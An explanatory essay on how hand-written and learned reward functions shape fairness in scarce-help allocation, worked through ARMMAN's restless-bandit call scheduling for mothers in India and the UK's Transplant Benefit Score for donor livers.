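# Hand-written and learned reward functions in algorithmic allocation, and what each does to fairness

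## How a reward function decides who gets help

Charities and public services often use algorithms to ration scarce help, such as donor organs, places in care programmes or phone calls from health workers. Such an algorithm ranks people by an objective, a quantity that it maximises with the help available. People either write the objective by hand or have another algorithm infer it from what experts do or ask for.

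Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, claim that hand-written objectives can be less fair than learned ones. In their simulation of a maternal health programme in India, a plausible hand-written rule left most high-risk mothers with no chance of a call. Other researchers would still write the objective by hand and add fairness to it explicitly.

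### The ARMMAN programme

ARMMAN is an Indian nonprofit that works on maternal and child health. Its mMitra service began in 2013, according to ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page. The service sends women free recorded voice messages once or twice a week through pregnancy and their child's infancy, and each woman chooses the language and time slot. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on the programme and reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months.

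A live call from a trained health worker can bring some of these women back. The worker encourages them to keep listening, answers questions and sorts out practical problems. But ARMMAN has a few tens of callers and thousands of mothers. In the data Jain and colleagues used, 2,127 women were eligible, but the callers could make only 71 calls a week. From April 2022, a system named SAHELI drew up the weekly call list, and Verma and colleagues report that more than 350,000 mothers benefited.

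The system models each woman as being in one of two *states* each week. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" otherwise. The *action* is to call her or not. The *budget*, K, is the number of calls the health workers can make in a week. Her four *transition probabilities* are her chances of engaging next week for each combination of current state and action.

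The *reward* is a number attached to each state. For every woman, SAHELI's reward is 1 in a week when she listens and 0 in a week when she does not. A *policy* is a rule that turns the current states of all the women into this week's call list. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over all women and all future weeks, with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later weeks count slightly less.

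This reward counts listening, which is only a stand-in for health. Verma and colleagues describe a later survey that checked the link through 1,554 interviews, completed about three months after the women's due dates. It compared women who had received calls with similar women whom the system had picked but nobody had called. On whether they were still taking calcium tablets, the first group scored 0.31 on average and the second 0.24. This is some evidence that listening is a reasonable stand-in, though taking calcium tablets does not establish that a mother is healthy.

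### From a reward to a call list

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the classic version a gambler chooses which of several machines to play while the others stay as they are. Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that if the unchosen machines, or projects, do not change, one can give each project a score that depends on that project alone, and always picking the highest score is optimal. In the 1980s, Peter Whittle dropped this assumption and let projects change whether or not anyone attends to them, just as mothers start and stop listening even when no one calls them.

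The change makes the model much more realistic but also much harder to solve. Each of the 2,127 women can be in one of two states, so the programme has 2 to the power 2,127 possible states, and the best call list in principle depends on every woman's state. Theorists have proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which is stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

Whittle got around this by loosening the budget, so that the planner only has to make K calls a week on average. A penalty for each call can then replace the budget, which splits the giant problem into one small problem per woman. Whittle expressed the penalty as a subsidy for *not* helping.

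1. Take one woman on her own and forget the budget. Since a call helps, the best plan is simply to call her every week.
2. Now add an imaginary payment, m, to the total reward for every week in which she gets no call. If m is tiny, calling is still better. If m is huge, leaving her alone is better.
3. Find the value of m at which calling and not calling are worth exactly the same in her present state. That value is her Whittle index.
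4. Do this for every woman, and call the K women with the highest indices. Next week, look up everyone's new state and repeat.

A high index for a woman means that only a large subsidy would make up for leaving her alone. The method assumes that raising the subsidy may add to the states in which leaving her alone is best but never removes any, a property called indexability.

Even then, the resulting list is an approximation. Niño-Mora notes that index policies are generally not optimal for restless bandits, although Whittle conjectured that they come close when the population is large. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) describes a test on ARMMAN data, with 1,000 calls a week, in which a different method earned about 200 more in average reward than the Whittle policy. The gap matters for efficiency, but a better method only maximizes the given reward more effectively, even if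 that reward is the wrong one.

### What the reward contributes to the ranking

With only two states, one can work out exactly how the index depends on the reward. Here r0 is the reward when a woman is not listening, r1 is the reward when she is, and D = r1 − r0.

This week's reward depends on the state she is already in, so a call cannot change it. A call can only raise her chance of listening next week. Let L, the *lift*, be the size of that rise, and let G be the total future value of her being in the listening state and not the other one. Then a call is worth γ × L × G. Leaving her alone is worth the subsidy m. The index is the m that balances the two:

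m = γ × L × G

The next step is to find G. Being in the listening state is worth D straight away, plus whatever head start is left a week later. Let ρ, the *persistence*, be the difference between her chance of listening next week if she is listening now and her chance if she is not. Then G = D + γ × ρ × G, which gives G = D / (1 − γρ). Putting this into the first equation yields

index = D × w, where w = γ × L / (1 − γ × ρ)

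Persistence can differ with and without calls, so the formula uses its value under whichever action is best in the woman's other state. That action is no call if the lift is smaller there than in her present state, and a call if it is larger. At the balancing subsidy, both actions are equally good in her present state, so one can assume the same action in both states, and the subsidy cancels out of G. The choice of action also depends only on transition probabilities, so for any D above zero, w does not depend on the reward.

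The relation agrees with the general method in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022), which finds the index by solving a set of linear equations in the rewards. With two states, these equations can be solved by hand. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) reaches the same form in a related model, where a clinic must contact patients to learn whether they are taking their medicine. The index in that model is the patient's reward multiplied by a factor that depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the clinic's current belief about the patient.

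Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the call list, because D stays the same. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same list as rewards of 5 and 6. The constant raises a woman's total reward whether or not she is called, so it gives no reason to call her. If the rewards in both states are equal, however high, D and her index are both zero.

If every woman has the same rewards, D is the same for all of them and the order depends only on w. The algorithm then ranks women by how much a call is likely to change their behaviour, and for how long. How badly off a woman is affects her rank only if it affects her response to a call. ARMMAN describes the selection in similar terms on its own page, saying that women are selected for calls "based on the likelihood of success".

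Two invented mothers show the size of the effect, with γ set at 0.9.

| | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Not listening now: chance of listening next week, without and with a call | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| Listening now: chance of listening next week, without and with a call | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.75 |
| w when not listening | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| w when listening | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Without calls, the two women behave identically. But when both have stopped listening, A's index is four times B's, because a call raises A's chance of listening by four times as much as B's. Suppose B has the dangerous pregnancy, and a planner doubles D for her to reflect that. Her index rises to 0.33, which is still below A's. The planner would have to value her listening more than four times as highly as A's to put her first.

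Giving weight to how long a benefit lasts can also work against people whose lives are less stable. In Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's model, a higher chance of lapsing never raises a patient's index and lowers it over part of the range, because the benefit of contact wears off sooner. A clinician might well see frequent lapses as a reason to give a patient more attention.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets rewards depend on features such as age and education, so that planners can shift priorities without changing the predictions. A planner who gives a whole group a single weight multiplies D, and hence every index in the group, by the same factor. A larger weight moves the group up relative to other groups, so calls reach further down its list. Whatever the weight, women in the group who are in the same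 state are still ranked by w.

Calculating the difference D is also a quick way to check a reward that is hard to read. Behari and colleagues illustrate the range of formulas their method allows with a reward of 1 for women aged 20 to 25 who are not listening, 10 for women of that age with a high-school education who are listening, and 0 in all other cases. D is 9 for the high-school group and −1 for women of the same age with any other level of education, so the total would be higher if the women in the second group stopped listening. Nobody proposed using this formula, but its effect is easy to miss.

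This analysis is exact only for two states. With more, the index depends on several differences between rewards instead of a single D. The deployed system, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), also adds "sleeping states" to the model because ARMMAN wanted a minimum number of weeks between calls to the same woman. These probably spread the calls somewhat more widely.

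### Choosing an objective and estimating a prediction

In the index, D is how much it matters that a particular person listens, which is a value judgement that listening data cannot settle. The other factor, w, is a prediction about how she will behave, and it can be right or wrong. Either factor may make an allocation look unfair, and each needs a different fix.

The predictions in this programme are fairly rough. Mate and colleagues began with records of 4,238 women, few of whom had received enough calls to show how a call affected them. So they grouped the women into 40 clusters by how they behaved without calls, pooled the records within each cluster, and trained a model to assign new women to a cluster from details such as age, income and education. Everyone in a cluster shares the same four transition probabilities, so there are only 80 possible index values (40 clusters, two states)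 for the whole population. A few clusters had no usable data on what happens after a call, and the researchers filled those gaps with a rule of thumb. The lift therefore has the least evidence behind it, although it affects the ranking most.

Even under a fixed reward, how the predictive model is trained also affects who gets a call. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained for accuracy with one trained to produce call lists with a high total reward, which is called decision-focused learning. On ARMMAN records, women who had already given birth made up 13% of those selected with the accuracy-trained model and 2.8% of those selected with the decision-focused one. Verma and colleagues report a later field trial with 9,000 women, in which the decision-focused model cut the loss of engagement by 31% relative to women who got no calls, compared with 10% for the accuracy-trained model. With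 decision-focused learning, the reward also shapes the predictions, so valuing and predicting are less separate in practice than the formula suggests.

### Two senses of unfairness

People who call an allocation unfair may be complaining about the *group gap*, the difference between groups in how much help or benefit they receive. ARMMAN staff told Jain and colleagues that the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. They thought the high-risk mothers should get more, since the others have more resources and social support. So a gap is not always a fault, and sometimes an allocation is unfair because it lacks one.

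The other complaint is *within-group exclusion*, where some members of a favoured group never receive help although the group as a whole does. Suppose there are 100 high-risk mothers, 100 low-risk mothers and ten calls a week. If each group gets five calls, there is no group gap in calls. But if the same five high-risk women get their group's calls every week, the other 95 get none. Giving all ten calls to the high-risk group would raise its average, but might still leave 90 of those women without a call.

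*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) reports that Whittle policies tend to give all the help to a small number of people and ignore the rest. Its model assumes that help benefits everyone, so the people these policies ignore would also have gained from a call, though less than others. One would expect this exclusion from index = D × w, because where D is equal, a woman with a low w in both states can stay below the cut-off week after week.

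Scarcity also leaves people out, even when the policy excludes no one. At 71 calls a week, ten weeks bring 710 calls for 2,127 women, so about two-thirds of them would get none even if nobody got two. Each woman's *chance* of a call distinguishes exclusion from bad luck. A weekly lottery would give every woman roughly a 29% chance of at least one call over those ten weeks. Under a Whittle policy, some women may have a chance close to 80% and others a chance of zero. Researchers can estimate these chances by simulating the programme many times.

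Both complaints can be about either calls or results. Herlihy and colleagues focus on equal opportunity, meaning access to the help, rather than equal outcomes. They do so because the planner controls calls directly but behaviour only indirectly, and because people differ so much in how inclined they are to follow a programme that equalising results could greatly reduce the total benefit.

Equal access also has a drawback, because giving every mother a turn probably leaves fewer of them listening at the end than letting the bandit choose whom to call. The field study by Mate and colleagues split 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. One group received calls in a fixed rotation, another received the same number of calls from the bandit's list, and the third got no extra calls. Compared with the third group, the rotation reduced the loss of engagement by about 5%, which was not statistically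 distinguishable from zero, and the bandit reduced it by 32%. The direct comparison between the rotation and the bandit is less certain (p = 0.098).

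## The maternal health case against hand-written rewards

### One reward for every mother

SAHELI uses the same reward for every mother, 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, so it orders the call list by predicted response alone and doesn't directly consider how badly a mother needs the information. As one would expect from such a reward, ARMMAN staff noticed that mothers at very different levels of risk received similar priority.

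"High-risk" here mostly describes a mother's social position, not a medical complication. Jain and colleagues scored risk from education, income and phone ownership. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) gives the cut-offs for a related survey. A mother counted as high-risk if she had less than a grade 10 education, had a family income under 10,000 rupees a month, or did not own the phone herself. About half of the women in the programme met at least one of these criteria. In Jain and colleagues' data, only 597 of 2,127 mothers (28%) were high-risk, so their cut-off was probably stricter.

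The same disadvantages may also make a mother less likely to respond to a call. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, describe a follow-up with 134 families who remembered a service call from a year earlier. About half said the woman listened more regularly because she had learned more about the programme, and another 8% said a new time slot had helped. But if a woman has no phone of her own and her husband takes the phone to work, persuading her may achieve little. The 0/1 reward then puts her low on the list because she lacks a phone, which is also what makes her high-risk.

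This does not always happen. The same paper compared the women SAHELI had picked with everyone enrolled. Women with little or no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled but 5.5% of those picked. Women from families earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up around 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those picked. ARMMAN wanted these groups to be overrepresented, and they were, even though the reward did not include schooling or income. The difference must have come from how these women behaved and what the model predicted about them, so a retrained model or a new group of mothers could reverse it. A group's share of the calls also does not measure how many of its members have no chance of getting one.

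### A reward that favours high-risk mothers

An obvious repair is to write the priority into the reward. Jain and colleagues tried a version with different numbers for the two groups:

| | Not listening | Listening | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk mother | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High-risk mother | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sixty simulations each covered ten weeks of the programme, with 71 calls a week for the 2,127 eligible mothers in Mumbai. Under the hand-written reward, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers (65%) had no chance of a call. Under a learned reward, which an algorithm inferred from the experts' stated goals, only 7 had no chance.

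Sixty runs cannot prove that a woman's chance of a call is exactly zero. A woman with a 5% chance in each run would still get no call in all 60 about one time in twenty. So a few of the 388 may have had a small chance and missed out by luck, but luck cannot account for most of them.

The comparison is a simulation with only one hand-written alternative, so it can't show that every hand-written reward would do as badly. It is still a serious objection because the reward looks reasonable. Someone checking it would see that it favours high-risk mothers, and as a group they do get the calls. The problem appears only in the results for individual mothers.

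### Why the repair failed

The formula from the previous section, index = D × w, explains the result. For low-risk mothers D is zero, so their index is zero however well they would respond. The 0.3 therefore has no effect on the call list, though it might look like a modest weight on their welfare. A planner who wanted a low-risk mother's listening to count 30% as much as a high-risk mother's would need to set her rewards to 0 and 0.3.

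For high-risk mothers D is 1, exactly as it was under the original reward. The repair takes low-risk mothers out of the competition, so the 71 calls reach further down the list of high-risk mothers. But the order of that list stays the same, and predicted response still determines it. A larger reward for the whole group would not reorder its members either, since it would multiply all their indices by the same number. (If D were zero they would all tie, and whatever rule breaks ties would pick the women.)

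An example with four invented mothers shows how this works. The programme can make one call a week, and γ is 0.9. Without calls, each mother has a 0.20 chance of listening next week if she is not listening now, and a 0.60 chance if she is. They differ only in how they respond to a call. In each cell, the first number applies when she is not listening and the second when she is.

| Mother | Chance of listening next week with a call | Index under the 0/1 reward | Index under the repaired reward |
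|---|---|---|---|
| P (low-risk) | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.26 | 0, 0 |
| Q (low-risk) | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.42, 0.17 | 0, 0 |
| R (high-risk) | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.56, 0.22 | 0.56, 0.22 |
| S (high-risk) | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.14, 0.07 |

Under the 0/1 reward, P gets the call whenever she is not listening. When she is listening, the call goes to R if R has stopped listening, and otherwise to Q if Q has stopped. S never gets a call, because even her higher index (0.14) is below P's lower one (0.26).

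Under the repaired reward, P and Q drop to zero and R gets the call every week. She gets it even when she is already listening and S is not, because 0.22 is still more than 0.14. After ten weeks R has had ten calls and S none, although their listening counts equally in the reward.

To give S a chance of a call, the planner has to reward her listening differently from R's. If S's listening is worth 3, her indices rise to 0.42 and 0.20, and she gets the call whenever she has stopped listening and R has not, which in the long run happens in about 38% of weeks. The average number of high-risk mothers listening in a given week falls only slightly, from 1.08 to 1.05.

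The learned reward must have done something similar, because it could not have cut the number of mothers without a chance from 388 to 7 unless D varied among the high-risk mothers. A person could in principle choose such values by hand, but the right value for S depends on her own w and everyone else's, and the real programme had 597 high-risk mothers.

### Enough calls for everyone

Scarcity doesn't explain why so many high-risk mothers were left out. The 710 calls available over the ten weeks were enough to call all 597 of them once, yet only 209 had any chance of a call. Every low-risk mother's index is zero, so all the calls would go to high-risk mothers as long as at least 71 of them had an index above zero every week. In that case, the 209 would get an average of about 3.4 calls each. A weekly lottery among the 597 would have given each roughly a 72% chance of at least one call.

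But in practice ARMMAN does not let the same women receive so many calls. Verma and colleagues (2023) explain that the "sleeping states" originally kept a woman off the list for three weeks after a call. In pilot tests, a first call brought back 30% of the women who had stopped listening, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%. The team and ARMMAN's experts then extended the wait to 12 weeks.

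With a 12-week wait between calls to the same woman, the 710 calls would have to go to 710 different women. The repaired reward would then reach every high-risk mother with an index above zero by the ninth week. So the exclusion in the simulation depends on allowing repeat calls and on assuming that the fourth call to a woman works as well as the first. This makes the result a weaker prediction of what would have happened in the field.

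But a limit on repeat calls can solve the problem only if health workers can make enough calls. In 2023, about 20,000 women a month were joining the programme and health workers could make 1,000 calls a week, enough to reach just over a fifth of the new arrivals. If half of those women are high-risk, as under the broader definition, most high-risk women would get no call even if low-risk women got none. The algorithm would still allocate calls in order of w, so the women left out would tend to be those with the lowest predicted response.

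Those predictions may also be hard to correct. Women who get no calls provide no data on how calls affect women like them, so an estimate that is too low can stay too low. In the first field trial, Mate and colleagues found that the bandit chose women from four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while the rotation drew on 20. If the estimates for the other clusters were wrong, the bandit's calls would have done little to reveal the error.

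### Field evidence for the simple reward

The best defence of the 0/1 reward is that call lists planned with it have worked in the field. In the first trial, all of the bandit's week-one calls went to women who had stopped listening, compared with 64% of the rotation's. By week seven, 31.2% of those women in the bandit's group were listening again, compared with 13.7% in the rotation's. A difference that large matters to an organisation with few callers.

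The results held up after deployment. Verma and colleagues (2023) followed 5,000 women for 12 weeks and compared them with a similar group who got no service calls. SAHELI cut the loss of engagement by 30.5%. The quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained the most, each hearing an average of 39 extra seconds of messages over the period, compared with an overall average of 12. So choosing women by their likely response did not help only those who were already doing well, at least for listening.

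The statistics behind the early trials were somewhat unreliable. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out that whether one woman gets a call depends on the indices of everyone else in her group. Standard tests assume that the women's results are independent, but for this reason they are not. The early analyses also added noise by comparing whole groups, including the many women the algorithm never picked.

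Their alternative compares only the women the algorithm picked in the treatment group with those it would have picked in the control group. In simulations this usually cut the width of the confidence intervals by more than half. They then reanalysed the 9,000-woman trial of decision-focused learning and confirmed its earlier conclusions. But the method measures the benefit to the women who were chosen, so a policy can score very well on it without ever calling most high-risk mothers.

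Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, used the same kind of comparison to test whether more listening led to healthier behaviour. Their trial, the source of the calcium tablet result in the previous section, covered 34,453 women who had enrolled between October and December 2023. They randomly divided the women into two groups balanced on stage of pregnancy and past listening. Health workers called women in only one group, and called each woman at most once.

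Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who got calls and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to then surveyed 701 women from the first group and 850 from the second. After matching women with similar Whittle indices, the researchers highlighted three questions:

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
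| Still taking calcium tablets | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron tablets | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.008 |

These results are encouraging but weak. Only two of the 22 questions the paper lists for this comparison have p-values below 0.05, and about one would by chance. Neither would pass a Bonferroni correction. The figures also leave out the third of the trial's three cohorts, which showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute the lack of difference to that cohort's already high level of listening. On the birth-weight question, a mother's answer counted as correct if she gave a weight of at least 2.5 (presumably kilograms), so the answers may reflect the baby's size as much as the mother's knowledge.

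The survey may also have selection bias. In the treatment group, it included only women who had answered the health worker's call, and they may have been more engaged to begin with. The control group had no such filter. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which should reduce the bias but may not remove it.

These trials compared lists planned with the 0/1 reward against no calls, a rotation, or lists based on predictions trained in a different way. None compared one reward with another. They are good evidence that the 0/1 reward increases listening and weaker evidence that it improves health, but they cannot show that it chooses the right mothers.

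The evidence on health is weakest for the high-risk mothers. The 2024 preliminary study by Dasgupta and colleagues enrolled 60,464 women but surveyed only the high-risk ones. Its main comparison used 218 matched pairs, and the woman in each pair who had received a call was chosen because her listening had risen relative to others. That choice should have made a benefit easier to find. The women who had received calls generally gave better answers, but the differences were too uncertain to establish an effect.

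## The same objection in deployed scoring formulas

The maternal health result comes from a simulation, but a system in daily use has drawn a similar complaint. Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked UK patients for many of the country's donor livers. Its predictions come from statistical models, but people chose what to predict and how to combine the results. Critics say these choices unintentionally put younger patients at a disadvantage.

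### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, 781 people were waiting for a liver on 31 March 2025. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre offered them to its own patients according to estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with one national ranking for livers from donors who died of brain injury, which make up about half the supply. The rest, from donors whose hearts had stopped, still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

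The designers considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust explains to patients. Offering livers by *need* puts the sickest patients first and keeps deaths on the waiting list low. Offering them by *utility* favours whoever would live longest after a transplant. As a compromise, the designers chose *benefit*, which is how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one.

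Measuring benefit takes two predictions. One model estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and another estimates how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer. NHS Blood and Transplant feeds in 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor. The score is a subtraction:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

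Both terms count only the next five years, or about 1,826 days. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the offer falls through, it passes to the next patient. Because the donor's details affect the score, the ranking can change with every liver.

The published scores are in days, so they depend on when a patient would die. Public explanations often describe the score instead as the difference in a patient's chances of being alive in five years. Without a transplant, neither a patient who would die next month nor one who would die in four years would be alive at five years, but the first would gain far more days from a transplant.

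Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the designers tested their choice by simulating allocation with the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone and the two combined. The simulations used patient records that had played no part in building the models. The designers compared deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and judged the combined score best. Both measures are totals, so they could not show whether one age group was gaining at another's expense.

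### What the five-year horizon hides

In 2024, researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease, combining records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh with representative synthetic data. They compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The figures below are medians, in days, except for the third row, which shows a difference.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
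|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Second row minus first | 712 | 1,336 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.)

The older group gains 624 days more than the younger group. The first row accounts for 598 of those days, or about 96%, because older patients would die sooner without a transplant. The second row, which reflects how well patients would do with a transplant, accounts for the other 26.

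The second row varies so little because the formula counts only the first five years of survival. Both groups are close to the maximum of 1,826 days, and a 30-year-old who might live another four decades with a new liver gets credit for five years at most. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the same point in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a liver is around 4.5 years for most groups. Because predicted survival without a transplant varies much more, subtracting it from this nearly constant number ranks patients mostly by need, although the scheme was meant to measure benefit.

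Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below about 1,095, while three-quarters of the older patients scored above about 1,116. To reach the older group's median score, a younger patient with typical post-transplant survival would need a predicted survival without a transplant of only about 256 days, but three-quarters of the younger group had predictions above 448 days.

Yet on the usual measures the two groups were equally ill. Both had a median score of 56 on UKELD, a British formula that estimates the severity of liver disease mainly from blood tests. Older patients could reach a benefit score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

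As a reward function, the score values each day of life at 1 through the end of the fifth year and at 0 after that. Few people would say that later years don't matter, and the developers do not seem to have meant that. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned that the cap would understate how much younger patients stood to gain.

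### Choosing a longer horizon

Counting more years is the obvious remedy, though a modest extension might change less than expected. In an invented example where two patients' futures are known exactly, the older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one, and the younger patient would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 with one.

| Horizon | Older patient's gain (years) | Younger patient's gain (years) |
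|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 15 years | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| No limit | 11.3 | 27.6 |

Doubling the horizon to ten years leaves the older patient ahead by the same 1.7 years, because both patients would still be alive then. The order reverses only at 13.7 years, when the horizon includes the older patient's death and some of the younger one's later life. Real patients die at less predictable times, so a ten-year horizon would probably help younger patients somewhat. It would also require predicting further ahead, using data from people who had transplants long ago, when treatment was different.

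Removing the limit would also be a value choice. The younger patient would then score much higher, although the older one will die within nine months without a transplant and the younger one could wait more than two years for another liver. The subtraction compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, so it leaves out the chance of a later offer. If another suitable liver is likely to arrive in time, giving this one to the more urgent patient could save both.

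This is probably the best argument for a ranking dominated by urgency, but it supports ranking by need, not by five-year benefit. It also assumes that waiting does little harm. In the BBC News article *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, liver transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton said that his younger patients deteriorate on the list, that this puts a successful transplant at risk, and that some die without one.

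Planners make a similar choice in the maternal health programme when they set the discount factor. With the factor of 0.9 used in the earlier examples, a week of listening ten weeks from now counts for about a third as much as a week of listening now. A lower factor would favour mothers who respond quickly over those whose improvement would last.

### Longer waits and fewer deaths

BBC News reports that under the old arrangements, patients aged 26 to 39 already spent an average of 172 days on the list, about 40 days more than patients over 60. After the change, the gap grew to 156 days. The "four times" in the headline seems to refer to this growth, since 156 is roughly four times 40, rather than to how long younger people wait compared with older people.

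Some clinicians make a stronger claim. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The 2024 modelling supports the weaker claim that many younger patients have to be much sicker than older ones before an offer becomes likely. That is still a serious disadvantage, but it differs from the result for high-risk mothers, most of whom had no chance of a call.

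NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by pointing to its effect on deaths. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the priority must be to stop people dying on the waiting list, where 69 had died the previous year. Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years (p < 0.0001). Survival from the date of joining the list also improved (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

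The scheme also seems to have removed one inequality while widening another. The 2024 modelling study acknowledges that death rates became equal across the age range after livers shifted from younger to older patients. The gap between age groups grew if fairness is judged by time on the list, but shrank if it is judged by the risk of dying there. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. This is broadly true when the supply of livers is fixed, but it applies equally to the 2018 adjustment.

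Later figures are less favourable than those from the first two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a routine monitoring report from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill to stay on the list.

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

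Each range covers several yearly groups of patients. The best years under the scheme were clearly better than any before it, but the worst were no better than before. The pandemic occurred while the scheme was in place and may account for some of the variation. The figures also don't isolate the formula's effect, because the UK moved from regional to national offering of livers at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this move may explain part of the early fall in deaths, since it brought livers to high-need patients in regions that had been short of them.

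Counting deaths also leaves out how people live while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations describe people who spent years before their transplant unable to work, or unable to sleep because of constant itching. The score counts each of those days the same as a day in good health. The organisations want quality of life to affect who gets an offer, though they accept that it is hard to compare across diseases. Including it would create another fairness problem, because adjusting for quality of life can give disabled people lower priority, as Narayanan and colleagues point out.

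### The fault that affected cancer patients

The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, who make up nearly a fifth of adults joining the list for a planned transplant. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised the score. When only the diagnosis was changed from no cancer to cancer, the waiting-list model predicted that the patient would live longer without a transplant, and every day added to that prediction was subtracted from the score. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got an offer through the formula.

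The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data sources. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways, which would make cancer appear to improve survival in the models' predictions. Each model could look sensible on its own, so the fault became visible only when someone ran the same patients through both.

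The prediction may have been partly right. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some cancer patients, but it does not explain why cancer should lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient.

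This fault was in the predictions, so better estimates would bring the scores closer to the scheme's existing goal. The five-year cap is a fault in the objective, because even with perfect forecasts the formula would give no credit for the sixth year.

The age gap may involve both kinds of fault. In the 2024 model, older patients' predicted survival without a transplant was less than a third of that of younger patients with the same disease severity. If that prediction is right, older patients need a transplant more urgently. But the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make it inaccurate. One likely source of bias is that the sickest patients tended to get livers first under the old system and then left the list, so nobody observed how long they would have lived without a transplant. A longer horizon would not correct this kind of error.

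### Revising the score

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the formula twice, keeping the five-year horizon both times. On 4 October 2022 it updated the estimates in both survival models, partly to correct how the formula treated cancer patients. In April 2025 patient organisations were still asking whether this update had worked. On 23 May 2023 the agency set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant.

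Software errors can also produce the wrong list, even when the objective is sound and the predictions are accurate. When the agency introduced new systems for kidneys and pancreases on 11 September 2019, an untested change accidentally entered the liver scheme and affected how many patients appeared by name in the rankings. Staff removed it eight days later.

A separate formal review, completed by the end of 2025, went further. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 responds to the review's draft recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and further clinical factors alongside UKELD. It also recommended that the calculation not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that patients be able to appeal.

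The present score already measures mostly need, so replacing benefit with need would probably matter less than changing how the score treats age. Since the two age groups in the 2024 model had the same median UKELD, a score built around UKELD should bring their rankings much closer together. Leaving out age would make the allocation more equal, but if older patients do die sooner at the same severity, it would also make the prediction worse. The formula would understate their urgency, and more of them may die waiting.

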